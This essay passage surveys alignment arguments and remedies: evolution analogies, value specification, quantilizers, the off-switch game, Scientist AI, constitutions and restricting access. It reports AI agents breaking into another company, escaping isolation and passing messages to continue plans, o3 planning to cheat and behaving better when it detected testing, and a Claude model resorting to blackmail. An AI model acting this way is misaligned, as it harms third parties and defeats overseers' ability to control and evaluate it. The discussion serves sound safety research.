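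Pope has a different objection. He argues that people pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more ideas, and that this could happen only once. Language models already learn from what people have written, so he doesn't expect a second jump of the same kind. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, replies that for knowledge to grow, people must also pick out the good ideas and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody taught them. Byrnes expects a large change when AI systems can do this in every field, including those where no program can check the answer.

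Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy and offers a replacement. He imagines a designer called Ev, who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted people to spread their genes. She gave them drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, tested them in Africa until they behaved as she wished, and then left them alone. Today she would find them drinking cola, taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them, and using hormonal contraceptives. Ev's tests were sound for the world she knew, but people later invented things that were not in it. An AI system that invents things would similarly keep putting itself in situations its designers never tested.

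Researchers also dispute whether Ev failed. Cannell and Grace both argue that people remain fairly well aligned with evolution's "goal", since most still want children and their descendants might one day settle other planets. Byrnes answers that it depends on what we suppose Ev wanted. If people replaced their DNA with a better molecule, she might be delighted or appalled, and we can't tell which from the story. He thinks the useful lesson is that she would be surprised.

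The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued, contrary to Soares, that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Most people don't know how to make a super-plague, for instance, but they firmly oppose making one, and they could teach a machine this preference long before it learned the biology. Byrnes accepts this for a machine robustly motivated to do what people want, but he doubts that the motivation would survive repeated changes in what the machine knows and can do.

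Much of this disagreement is about supervision. Ev went away for 100,000 years, but developers can check on a system every day. If people review each new discovery and give feedback on it, the system's goals are far less likely to drift. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for systems that keep learning and acting without supervision. Developers decide how much of this to allow, but they have a commercial reason to allow a lot.

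### Systems that understand too little

Some computer scientists draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the mismatch, and worry less that a machine will become too clever than that people will trust one that isn't clever enough. Brooks argued in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that people mistake performance for competence. If a man tells us that a photo shows people playing frisbee, we assume he knows what shape a frisbee is and whether a three-month-old could throw one. A program of that time could label the photo without any of this knowledge.

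In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Mitchell worried that, in the short term, we would give AI systems too much autonomy without fully understanding their limitations. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she blamed part of the confusion on "wishful mnemonics", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for words such as "understand" or "goal" that programmers apply to their systems and then take literally.

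Missile warnings show how bad this kind of mistake could be, even when the machine has no goal of its own. Early-warning systems have reported a moonrise and a flock of geese as attacks, and people recognised the errors in time. When the United States proposed a missile defence in 1983 that might have had to fire within seconds, many computer scientists objected that nobody would have time to catch such an error. The remedy is to keep people in charge of important decisions and to build systems that can detect when a situation is beyond their competence.

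Brooks's example is out of date, because today's models can easily answer his questions about frisbees. His warning has held up better, since models still greatly overestimate their chances of success on long software tasks. But weak understanding doesn't explain the July attack very well. Though competent enough to break in, the agents had a false belief about the scorer, as Brooks might have predicted, but many of them also understood that attacking another company was outside their task.

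### Whether language models refute the older argument

In October 2023, Barnett claimed in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. MIRI had spent years warning that human values were too complicated to write down, yet GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to moral questions.

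Barnett knew the standard reply, that the problem had always been making a machine care about human values, not making it understand them. He agreed that nobody at MIRI had expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. But he thought MIRI had also worried about how to get a usable description of human values, one that could rate any outcome and that designers could build into a machine as its goal. A machine that understands human values but lies about them or stays silent doesn't provide that description. In Barnett's view, GPT-4 came close to providing it, because anyone could ask whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

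He had some good evidence about the history. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. In 2010, Yudkowsky approved of a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

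Yudkowsky answered that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get all of it into the machine's preferences, and getting it into the machine's predictions isn't enough. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett replied that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

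A former collaborator of Yudkowsky and Soares added that the cauldron had been a toy problem for theorists. Nobody could write a formal description of an agent that would reliably fill the cauldron and then stop, even though the task sounds simple. Another participant objected that MIRI had presented this as a difficulty for real general-purpose machines, and that GPT-4 was roughly such a machine.

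The most useful part of the exchange concerned what designers could do with GPT-4's answers. One participant suggested that "ask GPT what is good" might now be a very short description of human values. Another replied that "phone a stranger and ask" was just as short, and nobody thought it solved anything. A third pointed out that a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be built into the machine and have access to all the machine's information. This is an advantage, but the machine's goals must still lead it to act on the answer.

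A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated the point. He wrote that around 2015, many people had expected designers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would pursue to its literal extreme. Language models mostly don't behave like that. *Alignment is proven tractable* gives the example of a child who asks where to find the farm their dog went to. The model worked out that it should tell the child to ask their parents.

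Barnett has the stronger historical argument, because MIRI did describe specifying values as a serious difficulty in itself. But early writing, including Bensinger's essay, also distinguished understanding values from caring about them, and later evidence has mostly made that distinction more important. For example, o3 planned to cheat and then said that the user wouldn't want it to, so the problem was not that it misunderstood the user.

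A subtler reply to Barnett was that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including human values and the wrong goals that would have earned the same reward in training. The outcome depends on which goal the training favours, and a model's good answers about ethics don't show which one that is.

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues returned to the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases that they thought revealed "alien drives", including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and a Grok model that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviors. They also objected to the suggestion that a friendly model may only be playing a part. They compared it to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which nobody believes without specific evidence. More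 generally, they complained that a theory can't be tested if it makes no predictions about today's systems.

They are right that the listed cases don't look alien, but human faults are not very reassuring in a much more powerful agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that superhuman abilities would be dangerous even in an agent with ordinary human self-preservation and moral flaws.

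### Weaker optimisation

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith describes the task as gaining enough control over an AI's motivations and its options. Most remedies mainly address one or the other.

One way to limit the harm from a flawed goal is to pursue it less hard. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts from a trusted pattern of behaviour, such as what human cleaners do. It ranks the possible actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q of that behaviour, keeping the actions' relative frequencies the same. With q = 0.01, a cleaning robot would choose at random from the top 1 per cent of what a human cleaner might do.

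No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original behaviour. So whatever the harms are, and even if nobody has thought of them,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the original behaviour

Suppose one cleaner in 10,000 would tape over the sensor, and that this does the family 1 unit of harm. The expected harm from a randomly chosen cleaner is 0.0001, so the expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 0.01. It reaches that limit if taping always gives the best dust reading, because taping then falls in the top 1 per cent of actions and makes up a hundredth of them. A robot that maximised the dust reading would then tape over the sensor every time.

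Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues studied, has a similar guarantee. It picks one of n ordinary answers, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the original behaviour is, and it covers only a single choice. If the robot makes 100 independent choices with a 1 per cent chance of disaster in each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. A quantilizer also can't find a brilliant plan that no cleaner would try, so a developer who wants such plans will be tempted to make q smaller.

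### Uncertain goals

Another approach is to make the agent unsure what its goal is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed a robot that wants whatever its owner wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose it is considering sealing the carpet. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to the family and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the owner decide:

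| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) | 4 |
| Switch itself off | no effect either way | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |

Letting the owner decide is best, because an owner who knows what she wants will stop the plan exactly when it is bad. So the robot, unlike one that counts only dust readings, has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

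This reason depends on the owner's judgement and the robot's uncertainty. If the owner makes the right decision with probability r, letting her decide is worth 12r − 4, which beats going ahead only when r is above two thirds. If the robot were certain that sealing the carpet was worth 10, it would gain nothing by asking her.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey objected that designers may get the robot's uncertainty wrong. If they forgot to include the possibility that the family hates sealant, the robot can't conclude that the plan is bad when the owner reaches for the switch, because it has no hypothesis in which the plan is bad. It concludes that she has made a mistake and carries on. This is the problem of the missing possibility again, and the robot's uncertainty helps only if it is about the right things.

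MIRI has made a related objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn from people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a machine that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, and it could ask everyone on Earth without ever reconsidering the paperclips. If the agent's list of possible goals includes the right one, its growing confidence is harmless, since it will end up wanting what people want. But people can't tell whether the list includes the right goal just by watching the agent ask questions.

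### Understanding without goals

Bengio and colleagues would rather separate understanding from goals altogether. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and doesn't try to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to design experiments, or as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high.

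A prediction can affect the world, as when a forecast sways an election. A system that learned to make its forecasts come true would be an agent. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a predictor on an objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the real world, and asking it to predict what would happen if it didn't exist. They also claim it would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more of that power should bring it closer to that solution. An agent, however, can use extra computing power to exploit a flaw in its goal.

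The story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes the main objection. Someone has built a text-predicting model with no wants, no memory and no ability to plan more than about ten seconds ahead. He asks it for a good way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it tells him to buy them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that repeatedly asks the model for ideas and runs the code it suggests for each one. He decides not to run the program. Running it might have created an agent out of a model that wanted nothing, because an agent is a good way to get paperclips.

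The story is only a thought experiment, but it shows a real weakness, which is that a system without goals stays harmless only if the people and programs around it don't automatically turn its answers into actions. Developers already connect language models to tools in much this way. The guardrail also has a weakness, because an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve is optimising against a proxy. The guardrail's errors therefore have to be rare even among the actions a clever agent would pick. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to pursue the plan.

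### Goals in words the model already understands

If language models understand ordinary moral language, designers may be able to use that language to set the models' goals. Anthropic tried this in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of written principles. It then judged which of two answers followed the principles better, and Anthropic used those judgements as a reward for further training. This nearly puts Barnett's suggestion into practice.

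In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for its instructions. Reasons can guide behavior in cases that the author of a rule didn't foresee. A robot given only the rule "do not tape the sensor" may coat the carpet with sealant instead. If it has learned that the sensor reading is meant to help the family keep a pleasant home, it has a reason to reject both the tape and the sealant.

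In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained o3 to reason about written principles against covert action before it acted. Its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But o3 often recognised that it was being tested, and it misbehaved less when it did, so the real improvement may be smaller.

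The constitution still has the problem of proxies, because training can exploit a model's judgement of whether an answer follows the principles, just as it can exploit the scores from Gao and colleagues' reward models. A model may also learn to give good reasons without being guided by them.

### Limited access

All of these remedies can fail if designers misjudge what an agent wants or how it reasons. Limiting what the agent can reach depends less on that judgment. Bengio and colleagues list limiting a system's knowledge to one field, restricting its actions, and preventing it from planning far ahead. A cleaning robot with no network connection can't rewrite the code on the front door, whatever its goals. The same precaution works for systems that understand very little. Knight Capital would have lost much less money if its staff had had a procedure for disconnecting a faulty router.

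Restricting an agent makes it less useful. People want assistants that can read their email, spend their money and work for days without supervision, and each of these abilities removes a limit. Restrictions also fail if the agent is clever enough to get around them. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation in July, and because they could leave messages for others to continue the work, limiting how long one agent ran didn't limit the group's plans.
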